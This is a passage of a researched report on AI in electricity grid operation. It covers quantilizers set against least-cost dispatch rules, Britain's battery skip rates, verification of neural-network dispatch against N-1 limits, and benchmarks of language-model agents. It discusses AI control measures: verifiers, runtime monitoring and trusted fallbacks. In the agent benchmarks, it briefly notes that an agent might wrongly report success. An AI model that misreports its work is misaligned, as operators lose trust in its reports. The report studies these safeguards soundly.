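The solver's tolerance is a form of satisficing and has the same weakness. With a tolerance of 2%, a program for the two-line city could return any transfer from 94 to 100 MW, and nothing would steer the program away from 100. Operators accept a tolerance because time is short, and a faster solver lets them tighten the tolerance. Real-time dispatch among plants already running is an easier problem, which solvers can usually solve almost exactly.

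Operator discretion is closer to real restraint, because a person who distrusts the model can choose not to follow it. But an override like those at ERCOT only adds a limit, and the program still searches just as hard within it.

### The duty to take the cheapest offer

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 defines economic dispatch as running power plants to serve consumers reliably at the lowest cost, within operational limits. ISO tariffs, the rulebooks that bind ISOs and their market participants, also provide for least-cost dispatch subject to security limits. An ISO would therefore have to change its tariff before it could pick at random among the cheapest tenth of dispatches.

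The N-1 rule is consistent with such a duty because it is one of the limits. The ISO still chooses the cheapest dispatch within the limits and can prove that it did. The quantilizer's extra 5 an hour is different because the ISO would be rejecting a cheaper dispatch that it had calculated to be secure.

Setting a price would also be difficult. With 95 MW flowing, the line limit no longer restricts the dispatch, so the whole grid has one price. The city's plant would lose money on everything it produced at a price of 1, while at a price of 2 the distant plant's owner would want to sell more and would ask why the ISO had refused.

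Britain's operator has a similar duty. Modo Energy's *Quick Take* (2023) describes it as keeping the lights on at least cost to consumers, which means always taking the cheapest available action first. When the control room takes a more expensive action, the industry says it has skipped the cheaper unit. Skips have caused a dispute that shows how plant owners react to them.

### Britain's skipped batteries

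British generators mostly decide their own output in advance. NESO then corrects the total through the Balancing Mechanism, a market in which it accepts offers to produce more and bids to produce less. NESO took more than 200,000 such actions in June 2026, according to its *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*.

In July 2023, Modo Energy, a market-data firm, put the battery skip rate at 91%. The following month the Electricity Storage Network, a trade body, complained to the operator that the rate had averaged 80% between November 2022 and May 2023. Energy-Storage.news' *UK* (2023) reported that battery revenues had just fallen sharply. In 2024 a group of battery developers also wrote to the operator. Their figures, reported in Energy-Storage.news' *UK’s Electricity System Operator ‘underusing’ battery storage to solve network constraints*, showed that the control room passed over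 some sites 90% of the time when the network was congested. According to Current±'s *NESO publishes plan to improve battery skip rates*, the developers argued that gas plants were running in place of cheaper batteries, which wasted clean power, raised bills and held back investment.

The two sides first needed a way to count. The operator had hired the consultancy LCP Delta to examine the complaints in September 2023, and it adopted a version of the consultancy's method, which NESO's *Skip Rate Methodology & Implementation guide* (2024) sets out. For each five-minute period, the calculation adds up the energy that NESO accepted, then ranks every available unit by price to find the cheapest way of supplying the same amount. Skipped volume is energy in that cheapest set that NESO did not use. The calculation then removes alternatives that the control room could not really have chosen, in five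 stages:

1. Offers from wind farms to produce more.
2. Units that need very long notice, and units that would worsen an overloaded part of the network.
3. Actions that the market's own records mark as taken for network reasons, which the method treats as justified.
4. Actions that would reverse an instruction the unit had already received.
5. Units that need 31 minutes' notice or more, and pumped-storage plants that would have to switch between pumping and generating without a pause.

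NESO publishes two skip rates, which differ only in the total they divide by. Suppose it accepts 10 MWh in five minutes, 4 MWh to relieve a full line and 6 MWh to balance supply and demand. Of the balancing energy, 2 MWh comes from gas plants even though cheaper batteries were available. The first rate divides that 2 MWh by all 10 MWh, which gives 20%. The second excludes the energy used to relieve the line and divides by 6 MWh, which gives 33%. For a single technology, NESO (2025) also divides the skipped volume by that technology's share of the cheapest set.

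When NESO calculates which units were skipped, it reduces each network limit by 5% as a safety margin, so a battery that could only have used the last 5% of a line's capacity does not count as skipped. The calculation doesn't yet exclude units that the control room was using to hold the frequency steady, so those can still count as skipped.

By this time the skip rate had become a public target. NESO released daily figures, put more control-room staff on battery dispatch, improved its dispatch software and doubled the maximum length of some battery instructions to 30 minutes. NESO now reports skip rates among its performance measures, and a government plan for flexible power uses storage skip rates as one of its measures of success, according to techUK's *Government NESO Ofgem publish Clean Flexibility Roadmap update* (2026).

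British control rooms passed over batteries at an average rate of 49% in the first half of 2025 and 38% in the first half of 2026, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform*. The rate for pumped storage fell from 59% to 49%. NESO's monthly rate for all technologies was 38–43% from January to May 2025 and 29–31% in the same months of 2026. NESO (2026) credits control-room tools that make it easier to follow the price order. Its presentation also describes the battery rate as constant during 2026, so most of the improvement for batteries probably came in late 2025.

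The fall in skip rates may not have lasted. NESO reported a combined rate of 39% for July 2026, excluding network actions, and in September the market-data firm Modo Energy published *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026). The 2023 figures predate the current method, so part of the fall from 91% or 80% comes from the change in how skips are counted.

The dispute is poor evidence that owners would reject restraint backed by a good safety case, because nobody claimed that NESO was skipping batteries as a precaution against errors in its objective. The skips that NESO could avoid came largely from its tools and procedures, and it set about removing them. The dispute does show that any departure from the price order is easy to see. The owner of a skipped unit knows its own offer was cheaper, and owners can now look up the skipped volume unit by unit. NESO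 can best defend a skip by giving a specific reason, such as a full line or a slow plant, but if a quantilizer passed over a cheap battery, the only reason the operator could give is that the choice was random.

### Whether an operator could defend the 1.7%

An operator could present the quantilizer's extra cost as insurance. In the earlier comparison of margins and blackouts, the N-1 rule cost the two-line city $2,000 an hour and a blackout cost $4 million. On that scale, the quantilizer's extra cost of 5 comes to $100 an hour, so it would pay for itself if it prevented one such blackout every 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years.

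This would be hard to show. Analysts can estimate the rate of line failures from past records, but no operator has a count of the errors a quantilizer guards against, which are unknown and do damage only at the cheapest dispatch. Ofgem rejected NESO's first inertia proposal for giving too little detail about its numbers, and those were far better founded than any estimate of these errors would be.

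The sums are also large enough to attract opposition. If PJM's generators spend about $20 billion a year, 1.7% of that is roughly $340 million, over 40% of the $790 million given earlier as a rough upper limit on the savings from dropping the N-1 rule. PJM's market monitor already objects to PJM lowering line limits by 5% without analysis to justify it. An operator worried about errors in its model could more easily defend a fixed margin on the equipment it had doubts about, because it could give a reason for the margin and an auditor could check the number.

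Mild optimization would meet little resistance where it adds no cost. When several British units offer the same price at the margin, NESO's method treats the control room's choice of any of them as correct. An operator could therefore pick among equal offers at random, or spread the work across them, without raising its skip rate.

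## Verifying learned dispatch models against N-1 limits

An operator that refuses to pay for mild optimization could still accept an AI system whose dispatch has to pass a safety check. Like SCED, the system would look for the cheapest dispatch within the limits, so it need not raise operating costs. Its appeal is speed. A neural network, a program that learns a task from worked examples, can propose a dispatch in a few thousandths of a second, which would let an ISO study many more forecasts and outages in the time available. But the network's dispatch can still overload a line even when it is close to the right answer.

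### Guaranteed safe AI in a control room

The framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the AI system's output affects its surroundings, and the specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier's guarantee doesn't depend on how the system works inside, so it can cover a neural network that nobody understands.

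Control rooms already have something like a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model is a network model combined with a state estimate, which reconciles many measurements into one picture of the present flows and voltages. The specification is the contingency list, with the limits that apply after each outage. The verifier is contingency analysis, which calculates the flows after every outage on the list and compares them with those limits.

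Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of the verifier, the specification and the world model by how much safety each would provide. Contingency analysis fits level 9 out of 10 as a verifier, because the list of contingencies is finite and the analysis can check every case for a single dispatch and establish that no breach occurs in the model. The specification fits level 3 out of 7, which covers hand-written rules about a limited set of properties that are easy to state formally. The world model belongs at about level 3 out of 5, which covers models that human experts have audited. Level 4 would require a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics, and linear flow equations that ignore voltage could not meet that requirement.

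The comparison is weakest for the world model. The framework requires this model to cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. A grid model is only a best estimate, as the blackouts in Ohio and Spain showed, and a contingency list can omit an important failure.

Security-constrained dispatch usually considers only the steady state that the grid would reach after an outage, not the seconds in between. *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints* (2025) describes a version that also limits how far the frequency may fall at each bus during those seconds. A neural network predicts the lowest frequency, so the dispatch problem doesn't have to include the equations of motion. The test used a small grid with one contingency because it was meant to compare computational methods. This approach fills a gap in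 the world model with a learned approximation, and Dalrymple and colleagues place trained black-box simulators at level 1. A verifier that relied on such a simulator would also have to bound its errors.

Small probabilities of model error add up over many dispatches. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system verified over n steps should meet its specification with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000 for each five-minute dispatch, this lower bound is about 97% for a day but only about 3 in 100,000 for a year. Most model errors would do no harm because no outage would expose them, but verification cannot rely on that.

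Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and keeping a trusted backup that can take over. ERCOT's operators already do some of this monitoring when they compare measured flows with calculated ones, and an ISO could keep its ordinary dispatch program as the backup.

The N-1 limits also don't account for cost, so an ISO would have to check separately for mistyped offers and for dispatches that were secure but needlessly expensive.

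### Checking each dispatch before use

An ISO could verify a learned model's output one dispatch at a time:

1. The model proposes a dispatch for the current demand, offers and network.
2. Contingency analysis calculates the flows on the intact grid and after each listed outage.
3. If every limit holds, the ISO sends the dispatch to the plants.
4. If any limit fails, another program repairs the dispatch, or the conventional solver starts from scratch.

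A check that tests each dispatch in the network model against every listed limit will reject any dispatch that breaks one, however bad the learned model is. Xavier and colleagues relied on the same kind of check when they used machine learning to predict which limits would matter.

Checking the learned model's dispatch, and running a conventional solver when it fails, takes computing time. Suppose the model and the check together take 5 seconds and the solver takes 60. If a is the fraction of runs that pass the check, the average time is 5 + 60(1 − a) seconds, so the model saves time only if more than about 8% of runs pass. When a run fails, the ISO waits 65 seconds, 5 seconds longer than with the solver alone. It would therefore have to keep the solver ready and leave enough time to run it before every deadline.

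An ISO can also check how close a proposal is to the cheapest dispatch without solving the whole problem. Suppose the model proposes sending 98 MW to the two-line city, at a cost of 302 an hour. Take any guess μ at the shadow price of the 100 MW limit. Then remove the limit, charge μ for each megawatt above 100 and give a credit of μ for each megawatt below it. With T megawatts flowing, the cost becomes

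400 − T + μ(T − 100)

Every secure dispatch is still allowed in this easier problem, and none costs more than before, so the problem's lowest cost can't exceed that of the best secure dispatch. With μ = 0.9, the formula becomes 310 − 0.1T, which has a minimum of 290 at T = 200. No secure dispatch can cost less than 290, so the proposal costs at most 4.1% more than the best one. This bound is valid even if μ is a poor guess, but a better guess tightens it. With the correct shadow price of 1, the bound rises to 300 and the gap is at most 0.7%.

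*Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* computes certified bounds differently, by carrying ranges of possible values through the calculation. It includes a set of N-1 line outages but treats the post-outage limits as soft, so it counts overloads instead of forbidding them. A bound for that problem therefore does not by itself show that a dispatch meets the N-1 rule.

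### Learned models that solve or repair

In *Loop-OPF*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) built a neural network in which each layer performs one step of an established optimization method. Each step raises the price of any line limit that the current dispatch breaks, then cuts the output of plants that load that line. The network repeats this until nothing changes. Training adjusts only the step sizes, which are two numbers for each grid.

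For the linear flow model with ordinary cost curves, Chehade and Zhu prove that if this design's steps converge, they converge to the cheapest dispatch that satisfies every limit. Bad training can slow the model down but can't change that answer. A model that has to stop before converging can still leave overloads.

They tested it on preventive N-1 dispatch for a 300-bus grid, where a single dispatch had to withstand each of 32 line outages. Across 2,000 test cases with different demand, every dispatch met all the limits to within 0.001 MW, and the cost gap from the optimum was less than a millionth of a percent. Two other learned models, which predict a dispatch in one pass, met the limits in only 1.4% and 15.7% of cases. With the timings in the example above, using the weaker one would take longer than running the solver alone. A repair step made both models' dispatches secure, but they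 were still at least 0.39% more expensive than the optimum.

The researchers excluded lines whose loss would split the grid, then chose the 32 most heavily loaded of the rest as the outages. A real contingency list would be much longer. The model's speed is less impressive than its accuracy. On the same grid without outage limits, it needed 2,048 steps to reach its final accuracy, half as many as before training. Each step takes at least 1.55 milliseconds, so the full run takes at least three seconds, and outage limits would make each step slower. In the tests of *AT-SKM-Net*, a conventional solver took 0.064 seconds on a 300-bus grid, although on different hardware. Any speed advantage over conventional solvers would have to come on larger problems.

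*AT-SKM-Net* repairs a dispatch predicted by a neural network, which also predicts which limits will restrict it. The program first moves the predicted dispatch to the nearest point where supply and demand balance at every bus. It then repeatedly samples the limits, finds the one in the sample that the dispatch breaks most, and shifts the dispatch towards satisfying it. Four fifths of each sample follows the network's predictions and the rest is random, so a wrong prediction can delay the repair but can't permanently exclude a limit from it.

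| Grid | Line outages | Time with AT-SKM-Net | Time with conventional solver | Cost gap, outages not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 79 | 5.0 ms | 14.8 ms | 0.008% |
| 118 buses | 177 | 8.1 ms | 31.6 ms | 0.025% |
| 300 buses | 322 | 10.6 ms | 64.4 ms | 0.110% |

The repaired dispatches broke no limits in these tests. Without the repair, the same kind of network produced dispatches within 0.07% of the lowest cost on the 300-bus grid that still broke some limits by a wide margin, so a small cost gap is not evidence that a dispatch is safe. The accompanying theorem shows only that the repair converges on average if it runs long enough, so an ISO would still have to check each dispatch.

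These tests also probably did not cover the N-1 rule. The problem as written has one dispatch shared by all the outages, but the reported problem for the 300-bus grid has only 960 inequalities, two for each of its 411 lines and transformers and two for each of its 69 generators. That is enough for only one network at a time. Securing a single dispatch against all 322 outages would take about 265,000 flow limits. The method seems to find a good dispatch for a grid that has already lost a line. That would help operators recover from an outage, but it is an easier problem than preparing for every possible outage at once.

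*Dispatch-Aware Deep Neural Network for Optimal Transmission Switching* (2025) concerns corrective security, in which the model responds to an outage by choosing which lines to switch and how to change plant output so that the grid returns within its limits. The model took about 0.01 seconds on a 300-bus grid and less on grids of 73 and 118 buses. A failed check is more serious at this stage. If a learned model fails before an outage, the conventional solver can take over while the grid is still secure, but after an outage a line may already be overheating while the solver runs.

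### How to find a neural network's worst case

The other kind of verification happens before anyone uses the model. The verifier takes a range of inputs, such as every pattern of demand between 60% and 100% of its maximum, and searches for the input that makes the model exceed a limit by the most. If it proves that no input in the range makes the model exceed a limit, no dispatch from that range needs a fallback.

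A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the sum x through an activation function. The most common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Its output is

z = max(x, 0)

Everything in such a network is linear except this kink at zero. A mixed-integer program can represent the kink exactly with a switch s, a variable that must be either 0 or 1. Suppose x always lies between −A and B, where A and B are positive. The conditions are

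- z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x
- z ≤ Bs
- z ≤ x + A(1 − s)

When s is 0, the second line forces z down to zero. When s is 1, the third line forces z to equal x. The whole verification then goes as follows:

1. Choose the range of demand.
2. Calculate the lowest and highest value that each neuron's sum can reach within that range, which gives A and B. Tighter values make the problem easier to solve.
3. Replace every ReLU with the conditions above.
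4. Add the linear equations that turn the network's dispatch into line flows.
5. Ask a solver for the demand that maximizes the overload.

A network with one neuron can compute the right transfer for the two-line city. The transfer T should equal the city's demand D up to 100 MW and stay at 100 MW above that, so T = D − z, where z = max(D − 100, 0) is the neuron's output. Suppose training gets one weight slightly wrong, so that T = D − 0.98z, and the ISO wants a guarantee for any demand from 80 to 200 MW. The neuron's sum, D − 100, then lies between −20 and 100, so A is 20 and B is 100.

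When s is 0, demand is at most 100 MW and there is no breach. When s is 1, the transfer exceeds the N-1 limit by 0.02(D − 100), so the worst breach is 2 MW, at a demand of 200 MW. Testing the network only on demands up to 180 MW would have found a breach of 1.6 MW but would not have shown whether a larger one was possible.

Each extra neuron can double the number of switch settings. A network with 150 neurons can have 2¹⁵⁰ of them, although solvers can rule out large groups without trying each one. Finding the exact extremes of a neural network's output is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every network, but particular networks can still be easy to solve.

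### The first guarantees for dispatch

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), Venzke, Qu and colleagues introduced this method for neural networks that predict a dispatch. They used linear flow equations, seven test grids of 9 to 300 buses, and neural networks with three layers of 50 neurons. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum.

The verifier found much larger line overloads than sampling did. On the 118-bus grid, the largest overload in 100,000 samples was 15.6 MW, while the verifier found one of 511 MW. On the 300-bus grid, the figures were 693 MW and 3,449 MW. For the 57-bus grid, the researchers proved that no demand in the range could make the model overload a line. Across all seven grids, the work took less than five minutes on average on a laptop.

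They also looked for the demand at which the network's dispatch would cost the most compared with the optimum. The largest excess ranged from 1.6% to 3.8% across the five smaller grids. On the two largest, with 162 and 300 buses, the solver had not found an exact answer after three hours.

One shortcut weakens these guarantees a little. To save time, Venzke and colleagues treated any neuron that was always on or always off in their samples as permanently so, which covered more than half the neurons. An unusual pattern of demand might flip one of them, and the verifier would miss it.

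The worst breaches occurred at the edges of the demand range. When the researchers narrowed the range from 60–100% to 68–92% of maximum demand, the worst breaches on three of the grids fell to less than a fifth of their original size. An ISO could therefore train a model on a wider range of demand than it planned to use the model for, but it would need a fallback whenever demand left the narrower range.

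### Worst-case guarantees for AC power flow

Linear flow equations leave out voltage, and voltage problems caused the Iberian blackout. The full alternating current (AC) equations include voltage, but they are not linear, which makes exact verification far harder. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used approximate bounds instead. Their method draws a straight line above and below each curve or kink and carries these lines through the network. This gives a ceiling that the true worst case can't exceed, although the ceiling may be far too high. The calculation is fast enough to repeat during training, so training can push the ceiling down.

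After training, a more thorough program tightened the ceiling by splitting the range of inputs into smaller parts. The program gives only yes-or-no results, so the researchers used it to check whether a breach always stays below a given size. They tried a smaller size after each yes and a larger one after a counterexample or a timeout. The smallest confirmed size became the guarantee.

They tested grids of 57 to 793 buses, again with each load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. One type of network predicted the voltage at every bus, from which the verifier could calculate everything else. The table gives the amounts by which its dispatch could push a generator past its limits, taking one unit as 100 MW, the usual convention for these grids:

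| Grid | Guarantee, ordinary training | Guarantee, worst-case training | Largest breach in tests, ordinary training | Largest breach in tests, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 6,889 MW | 73 MW | 10 MW | 30 MW |
| 118 buses | 7,098 MW | 232 MW | 121 MW | 148 MW |
| 300 buses | 17,185 MW | 1,720 MW | 380 MW | 370 MW |
| 793 buses | 382,000 MW | 466 MW | 75 MW | 76 MW |

The guarantees improved greatly, but the breaches in tests hardly changed. A ceiling of 382,000 MW is almost 30 times the total demand on the 793-bus grid, so it mostly reflects how loose the bounds were. Worst-case training seems to have made the network much easier to verify, but there is less evidence that it made the network behave better. Easier verification is still valuable because an operator can rely only on what has been proved.

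The guaranteed bound on line-flow violations fell to zero on the 57-bus grid and to at most a seventh of its earlier value on the others. On the 793-bus grid, the bound on voltage violations fell to 35% of nominal voltage, which is still far too much for a real grid. Spain's upper limit in April 2025, for example, was less than 9% above nominal.

Giraud and colleagues suggest that an operator could cap any generator output that exceeds its limit. But another plant would then have to produce more, which would change the power flows, so a guarantee for the original dispatch would no longer cover the adjusted one.

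The network that predicted voltages was 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as the conventional solver. With worst-case training, its generation costs came within 1.2% to 4.2% of the solver's. A 4.2% gap would equal $840 million a year at the generation costs assumed earlier for PJM. Worst-case training also increased the training time for the 793-bus grid from 20 hours to 28.

The predicted voltages did not quite fit the actual demand either. On the 793-bus grid, they matched the demand at individual buses to only about 85% for active power and 72% for reactive power. The guarantee therefore applies to a grid whose customers use somewhat different amounts of power than the real customers do.

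A second type of network avoided this problem by predicting only each generator's output and voltage and leaving the rest to a conventional power-flow program. Supply then matched demand exactly, and the combination was still 40 to 140 times as fast as a full solution. But the verifier could not analyze the conventional program's calculations, so it produced no guarantee for line flows, the main quantities the N-1 rule limits.

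### From the intact grid to the N-1 rule

The guarantees from Venzke and colleagues and from Giraud and colleagues cover only the intact grid. With linear equations, a verifier could also cover outages without new theory, because the flow on a line after an outage is still a linear function of the dispatch. It would solve one more mixed-integer program for each outage. In the 2020 tests, solving for the worst breaches took 1.4 minutes on average after the bounds were computed. At that rate, 322 outages would take about seven and a half hours on one laptop. A large grid could take much longer, because the average includes some very small grids. However, the outages are separate problems, so many computers could share the work.

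Verification is harder for AC power flow. The verifier would have to bound the voltages after each outage as well as in the intact grid, and the bounds for the intact grid are already too loose to use.

Even a complete proof would apply to only one trained model, one network and one range of demand. ISOs take lines out for maintenance and switch them to relieve congestion, and each change would require a new proof unless the original covered many networks. Contingency analysis checks each dispatch on whatever network is in service. Until the proven worst-case breach is zero, an ISO would still need that analysis, and the proof would mainly show how far a rejected proposal could exceed the limits.

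## How grid operators use AI and what shapes their adoption

Learned dispatch models are still mainly a research subject. ISOs have so far used AI to forecast demand, read documents and look for errors in data. A person or a conventional program still determines what the power plants do.

### Forecasts, connection requests and bad data

Forecasting is the oldest use of AI on the grid, and many utilities have predicted demand with neural networks since the 1990s. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two newer tools. One predicts how much energy the batteries on the Texas grid will hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers with flexible consumption. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps and up to a week ahead in hourly steps. Each tool averages the predictions of several machine-learning models. Staff read the results on an internal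 website, so the forecasts affect the grid only through people's decisions.

Ordinary demand forecasts have a more direct effect, because the ISO's scheduling program takes them as an input. The program will keep every line within its modelled limits, but it can't detect an error in the forecast. If the forecast is 2% too low on a day when Texas needs 80,000 MW, the schedule is 1,600 MW short, which is like losing a large nuclear unit, and reserves have to make up the difference.

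Forecasting models also get worse as customers change their habits. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, report that PJM's weekday peak demand fell by an average of 10.4% in the spring of 2020, during the pandemic, so older data became a poor guide. Someone has to notice such a change and retrain the model. PJM once tried to forecast the power it exchanges with neighbouring grids, and one model did exceptionally well in tests. But volunteers had built it alongside their regular jobs, and PJM ended the project because it had nobody to maintain the model, not because of safety concerns.

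PJM also uses AI to handle requests from companies that want to connect new power plants. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) describes HyperQ, a tool that PJM deployed with Google's Tapestry. HyperQ checks, for instance, whether a developer has proved it controls the land for its project, and flags possible gaps for staff. A mistake by HyperQ might delay a project but couldn't overload a line, because engineers still study each connection separately. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM and the utility Duke Energy are having success with AI in parts of this process.

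Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connection planning. Models that predict the results of engineering studies would affect grid security more directly than a tool that reads applications, but planners would usually have time to check a prediction with a conventional simulation.

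ERCOT's most relevant project for the argument about cautious AI is a tool that looks for faulty prices. ERCOT staff found that most pricing anomalies in the real-time market came from wrong input data in SCED, the dispatch program. The existing rule-based checks take a lot of time and could miss some errors for more than six months. In August 2025 ERCOT was developing a replacement that combines statistical tests with machine learning to find anomalies and trace their causes, and staff would investigate what it flagged.

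Wrong inputs can make a program minimize the wrong cost, which is one of the dangers mild optimization is meant to reduce. ERCOT looked for the errors and corrected them, but left SCED's cost minimization unchanged. PJM had less success when it used anomaly detection on bids for rights to congestion revenue. An unusual bid was not evidence of wrongdoing, and PJM had no procedure for acting on one.

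### Outages, advice and control

Khan lists outage planning among the tasks that AI could improve at PJM, but an earlier experiment shows that this can be difficult. PJM's staff read outage tickets, the notices that line owners file before they work on equipment, to find out when new equipment will go live. If the network model lacks a new line, security checks don't test the actual grid. Reading the tickets manually is slow and prone to error, so researchers trained models to classify them. But the models had few examples of new equipment to learn from, and companies wrote their tickets so differently that each company's text had to be prepared separately. PJM decided to keep relying on human judgment.

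Another experiment used machine learning to suggest which customers to disconnect in an emergency. During a violent windstorm in 2022, PJM told the utility American Electric Power to disconnect customers in advance because the next failure might have started a cascade. Sixteen transmission outages had already occurred, and ten contingencies threatened several limits at once. According to Walter and colleagues, PJM's tools and procedures were designed for the usual case of one contingency and one limit. PJM's researchers developed a method that calculates how much demand to cut to relieve all the limits together, then uses machine learning to suggest alternative groups of local circuits to disconnect. The method worked in tests, but PJM staff concluded in internal discussions that an operator would still have to verify each plan before sending it to a utility.

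Other advisory tools are less directly involved in controlling the grid. PJM gave a group of employees a chatbot that searches its manuals and tariff, and found it imperfect but useful. ISON (2024), a network of system operators, describes similar assistants for staff, along with research into AI that supports decisions in operations and planning. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the U.S. Department of Energy is funding tools to help operators in real time, as part of the Genesis Mission programme. ERCOT has suggested that language models could recommend emergency actions, including cutting off customers, but it listed this as a possibility, not a project.

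ERCOT also listed speeding up its security-constrained optimal power flow, a calculation related to SCED, as a possible use of machine learning. This use is close to the learned dispatch models. The calculation takes so long that ERCOT has to limit the number of studies it runs in real time, and machine learning might allow more. ERCOT called its assessment of such uses preliminary.

Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, wrote in October 2026 that PJM was "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" and that the operator's discretion mattered more than ever. That still leaves room for AI in automated control, which grids already use. Relays disconnect lines automatically, and SCED sends new targets to power plants every few minutes without a person approving each one. Operators supervise this automation and override it when they distrust it. Their role would change little if a learned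 model proposed dispatches inside SCED and contingency analysis checked each one. An AI system that decided when to override SCED, however, would take over the discretion that PJM wants to keep for people.

### Tests of language-model agents

Since 2025 researchers have also tested language-model agents on grid problems. An agent can run other software, read the results and choose its next step. *GridMind* (2025) follows the usual design, in which the language model interprets a request and plans the work while conventional solvers do every calculation. Before the agent explains a result, the program confirms that the solver reached a solution and that supply and demand match to within a small tolerance. A second agent simulates the loss of each piece of transmission equipment in turn and reports the weak points.

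*Grid-Agent* (2025) tested six language models as agents that had to remove violations, such as voltages outside their limits, from simulated networks. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in every case and took less than six seconds on average, while two larger models took more than 16. The smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, had a low success rate, but the solutions it did find tended to use few actions. Sometimes a single switching operation cleared many voltage violations.

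Another agent found a different task much harder. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which tried to repair grids after contingencies in 39 scenarios. It removed every violation in 17 of them, or 43.6%, and reduced the total number of violations from 497 to 237. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Test grid | Scenarios | Fully repaired | Fully or partly repaired |
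|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| 30 buses | 13 | 6 | 9 |
| 57 buses | 13 | 3 | 7 |

Part of the decline came from a cap on steps. The agent averaged 13 calls to other software per scenario on the smallest grid and 42.5 on the largest, where it often hit the cap. A higher cap or a stronger model might improve the results. Still, the repair rate fell by more than half between the 14-bus and 57-bus grids, and the networks that ISOs run are far larger.

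The researchers counted a repair as successful only if a simulator, rerun on the altered network, found no violations, regardless of what the agent reported. A control room could apply the same rule, so that an agent that wrongly reported success would waste time but not endanger the grid.

*RestoreBench* (2026) tested seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on power-flow calculations that find no solution, a problem ERCOT's operators also face. The 46 test cases used a 118-bus grid, and each needed one or more corrections. Models that worked as agents generally succeeded more often than the same models used as chatbots, but they took longer, and teams of agents took longer still. The extra time matters in a control room, where a failed calculation may be a sign of collapsing voltages.

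Success rates also may not show how an agent reached its answer. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) asked agents to find the most damaging pairs of simultaneous line failures on a 39-bus grid, with a limited budget for checking candidates. The researchers recorded whether each agent found the worst pairs, and also whether it wasted checks on duplicates, formally submitted its answer and backed its report with evidence. A grid of this size has only about a thousand pairs of lines and transformers, so a conventional program could try them all. The test is more useful for measuring whether an agent can follow an engineering procedure and leave records that someone else can audit.

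All these tests used simulated grids, and a simulator had to confirm any success the agent claimed. The tests support using agents to propose remedies, but they are weak evidence for letting an agent act on a real grid by itself, even though developers have since released stronger models.

### Dalrymple's case for proof before deployment

David Dalrymple, who led the work on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, thinks that verified AI could make grids safer and cheaper to run. At the time he directed the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) argues that operators don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they "(rightly)" leave a wide margin, keeping fossil-fuel plants ready even when renewable power is plentiful. This wastes renewable energy and costs money. It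 argues that AI could allow a narrower margin by improving forecasts of supply and demand, making better use of batteries and detecting trouble sooner.

Dalrymple argues that operators can't responsibly take that step with AI that has only passed tests. Tests cover a tiny fraction of the situations a grid can get into, and fixing the failures they reveal may cause new ones. For example, a rule against shutting down plants when demand is high could block a shutdown that an emergency requires. Good test results also don't measure the risk in untested conditions. Dalrymple therefore wants a mathematical proof that the AI system will keep the grid within stated bounds. A separate program would check the proof before deployment, and operators would then monitor whether the real grid still matched the model used in the proof.

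On this view, verified AI lets operators sacrifice less efficiency for safety, whereas a quantilizer requires them to sacrifice more.

In the two-line city, corrective security cut the hourly cost from 300 to 250 but left the city dependent on fast action after an outage. A controller proven to bring the surviving line back within its limit before it overheats would give the operator a reason to accept the cheaper dispatch. Guler's results from New England suggest that such savings are real. But the proof would also have to cover the alarm, the communications link and the generators' response, because the controller depends on all three.

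Other margins would still be needed even if AI software were verified. If a 1,800 MW nuclear station fails, something has to replace the lost power. AI might find a cheaper mix of batteries and power plants to hold in reserve, but the reserve would still have to exist. Britain's yearly balancing costs, which Dalrymple puts at more than £3 billion, are therefore a poor guide to what verified AI could save. NESO put the cost of controlling frequency, the part that depends most directly on inertia and reserve, at £266 million a year before its latest proposed cut. Much of the rest pays for changing where power is generated when lines are full. Better control could reduce that cost, but some of it will remain until there are more lines.

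The blackout in Spain and Portugal also shows how much a proof of safety depends on the specification. One of Dalrymple's example requirements, written before investigators had finished their work, is that voltage never fall below a set level. But the blackout came from voltage that was too high, so a controller proved to meet only that requirement could have let it happen. An upper limit is easy to add once someone has thought of it, but a proof doesn't cover requirements missing from the specification.

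### How a proof could cover a controller

A dispatch program chooses a set of generator outputs, which contingency analysis can check before anyone uses them. A controller that responds within seconds is harder to verify because its actions change the conditions it faces next. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, Ammann accepts that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible. He proposes using certificates instead, mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check.

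The classic example is a Lyapunov function. It assigns a number V to each state of the system, zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If V falls continuously whenever the system is away from the desired state, then under standard conditions the system moves towards that state. For instance, let x be the difference between a grid's frequency and its normal value, and suppose a controller makes it shrink at the rate

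dx/dt = −kx

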